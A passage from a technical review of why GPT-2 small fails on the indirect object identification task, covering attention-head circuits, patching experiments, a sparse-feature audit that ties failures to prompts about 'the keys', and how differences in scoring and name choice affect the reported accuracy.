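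The selected heads repeated many more of the errors than either of two controls, which makes the improvement more convincing. Adding a constant preference for the subject's name, adjusted to lose as many correct choices, repeated only 20.4% of the errors. Random additions of similar structure repeated between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%, which suggests that some of the missing influence is spread widely across the model.

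### How the object and the right name cause errors

The added heads affect the answer in two ways. One is to bring in information about the object. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney". The information about the object changes what the S-Inhibition Heads read at the second "Courtney", and their output then makes the Name Movers attend more to the subject. When the researchers patched only this changed output into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

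They next replaced only the information that the added heads read from the object, using information from the word "snack" instead. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-Inhibition outputs fixed, the model got 68 of those 107 wrong again. The object therefore affects the answer partly through the S-Inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found in 2022, and partly by another path.

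These results support the 2022 guess that knowledge about the gift enters from outside the circuit. They don't show what that knowledge is, and some object words could simply disturb the S-Inhibition Heads. Zhang and colleagues traced only errors that their additions had recovered, so the 56 errors that the larger circuit still misses may have other causes.

The second way these errors arise starts at the indirect object, which is the correct name. Five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) write to this position, and later MLPs transform their output. This changes the keys that the Name Movers match against, so the positive Name Movers retrieve the correct name less and the negative ones retrieve it more. Both changes favor the subject. Patching in only these keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The other intervention reproduced 120, so at least 18 errors must respond to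 both.

Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are Duplicate Token Heads, and the 2022 circuit includes them only at the second mention of the subject. In an ordinary IOI prompt, the indirect object has no earlier mention, so the heads must be doing something else at that position. A list of heads without positions would not show that the same head can evidently have different effects at the two positions.

The published example of this second route is a prompt where the correct name is "Katie" but the model favors "Vanessa". "Katie" is also one of the failing names in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*. Perhaps the first layers give "Katie" a key that the Name Movers match poorly. One example can't establish this, but it suggests how a name could cause errors even when the model uses the same later heads.

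Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each name or name order occurs among the errors. Counting the 640 errors by name would show whether a few names account for most of them. Counting them by order would show whether BABA prompts are also harder when the model only has to choose between the two names.

### Forty-five prompts about keys

The object matters even more in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the sparse-feature audit from May 2026. Its 300 prompts combine four templates, 29 names, eight places and eight objects. GPT-2 small failed on 61 of them. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Accuracy differed little between templates. The audit doesn't break down the failures by name.

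The audit used logistic regression on the residual stream before layer 8 to predict failure. It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed prompt gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| What the predictor uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491, labelled "cryptographic keys" | 0.839 |
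| The 100 features most strongly associated with success or failure | 0.927 |
| All 768 numbers of the residual stream | 0.929 |

A predictor that checked only whether the object was "the keys" would catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of the 239 successes. Its AUC would be 0.838, almost exactly that of feature 17,491, so using the feature has practically no advantage over reading the prompt. This is unsurprising because the audit averaged the features over the last three tokens, which in these prompts are "the", "keys" and "to".

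Across five random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 was the strongest correlate of failure in only one run. In the 255 prompts without keys, only five features remained significantly associated with failure, compared with 146 in the full set. The audit therefore identifies one phrase with a high failure rate but gives little information about the remaining 19 failures.

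On these 45 prompts, GPT-2 small may be continuing with "the" rather than choosing the wrong person, since "the keys to the" is a common English phrase. This would also explain why setting the "cryptographic keys" feature to zero didn't help. The audit doesn't report what the model wrote instead of the correct name, but comparing the logits of the two names would show whether the model favors the wrong one.

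### Why accuracy ranges from 80% to 99%

In the audit, the model generates three tokens, each the most probable one, and succeeds only if the first word or number in the output is the right name. In most other studies, the right name only has to score higher than the subject's. If the right name, "Mary", has a logit of 15, the subject's name, "John", has 11 and "the" has 16, the prompt counts as a failure in the audit but a success in the 2022 analysis.

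| Source | Definition of success | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | IO scores above S | fifteen templates, 100 names | 99.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | IO scores above S | fifteen templates, 100,000 prompts | 99.1% |
| The "Cedar Park" control prompts | IO scores above S | eight templates, 16 name pairs | 95.4% |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, without keys | right name comes first in the output | 255 prompts | 92.5% |
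| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, all objects | right name comes first in the output | 300 prompts | 79.7% |

The keys account for about 13 of the roughly 20 percentage points between the audit's result and the 2022 figure. Stricter scoring could plausibly account for most of the rest. In all twenty examples printed by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, "the" is among the model's three most probable next words, so it often competes with the right name. Haklay and colleagues report 92.5% for ABBA and 87.1% for BABA, similar to the audit's result without keys, probably because they also count other words as errors.

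The audit describes its eight objects as those from the 2022 study, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack. Only the drink appears in both lists. The audit's result for keys therefore applies to new prompts and can't explain errors on the original ones.

The scoring is the same as in 2022, so it can't explain the lower accuracy on the "Cedar Park" prompts. Those prompts contain an extra place name and use only 16 pairs of names. Each pair is 6% of the set, so one difficult name could lower the accuracy by several points.

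The 98.9% to 99.8% that He and colleagues report comes from 12 templates and 149 names. It agrees with the other high figures, but even this longer list contains only names that GPT-2 encodes as a single token.

### Rare, long and non-English names

There is much less evidence on the effect of names than on the effect of name order. Several studies compare ABBA with BABA directly, using patching, feature analysis or tracing, but the main test of individual names covers only the original English list and measures only whether the model succeeds. We found no systematic IOI test of GPT-2 small that uses rare, multi-token or non-English names, or that compares typically male with typically female names.

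A list restricted to single-token names will tend to leave out rarer names, and it won't represent all groups equally. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that single-token names tend to be more frequent, and that White male names are especially likely to be single tokens for GPT-2. Asian names are often single tokens too, probably because they are short. They average 4.4 letters in the paper's data, compared with about 6.5 for Black and Hispanic names.

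*Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) studied GPT-2 fine-tuned on a task about everyday social reasoning. It found that the last-layer representations of rare names were less similar to one another than those of common names. This is a reason to test rare names on IOI, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small would do worse on them or use different attention heads for them.

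A two-token name could change the early part of the circuit. In an ABBA prompt, the token after the first piece of S1 would be the second piece of the name instead of "went". The Induction Heads would then attend from the first piece of S2 to the second piece of S1, as they would for any repeated two-token word. They might attend to "went" only from the last piece of S2, and the S-Inhibition Heads would have to read from there. Patching each piece separately would show where the position signal ends up. Scoring would also need care, because two names that begin with the same token would have the same first-token score.
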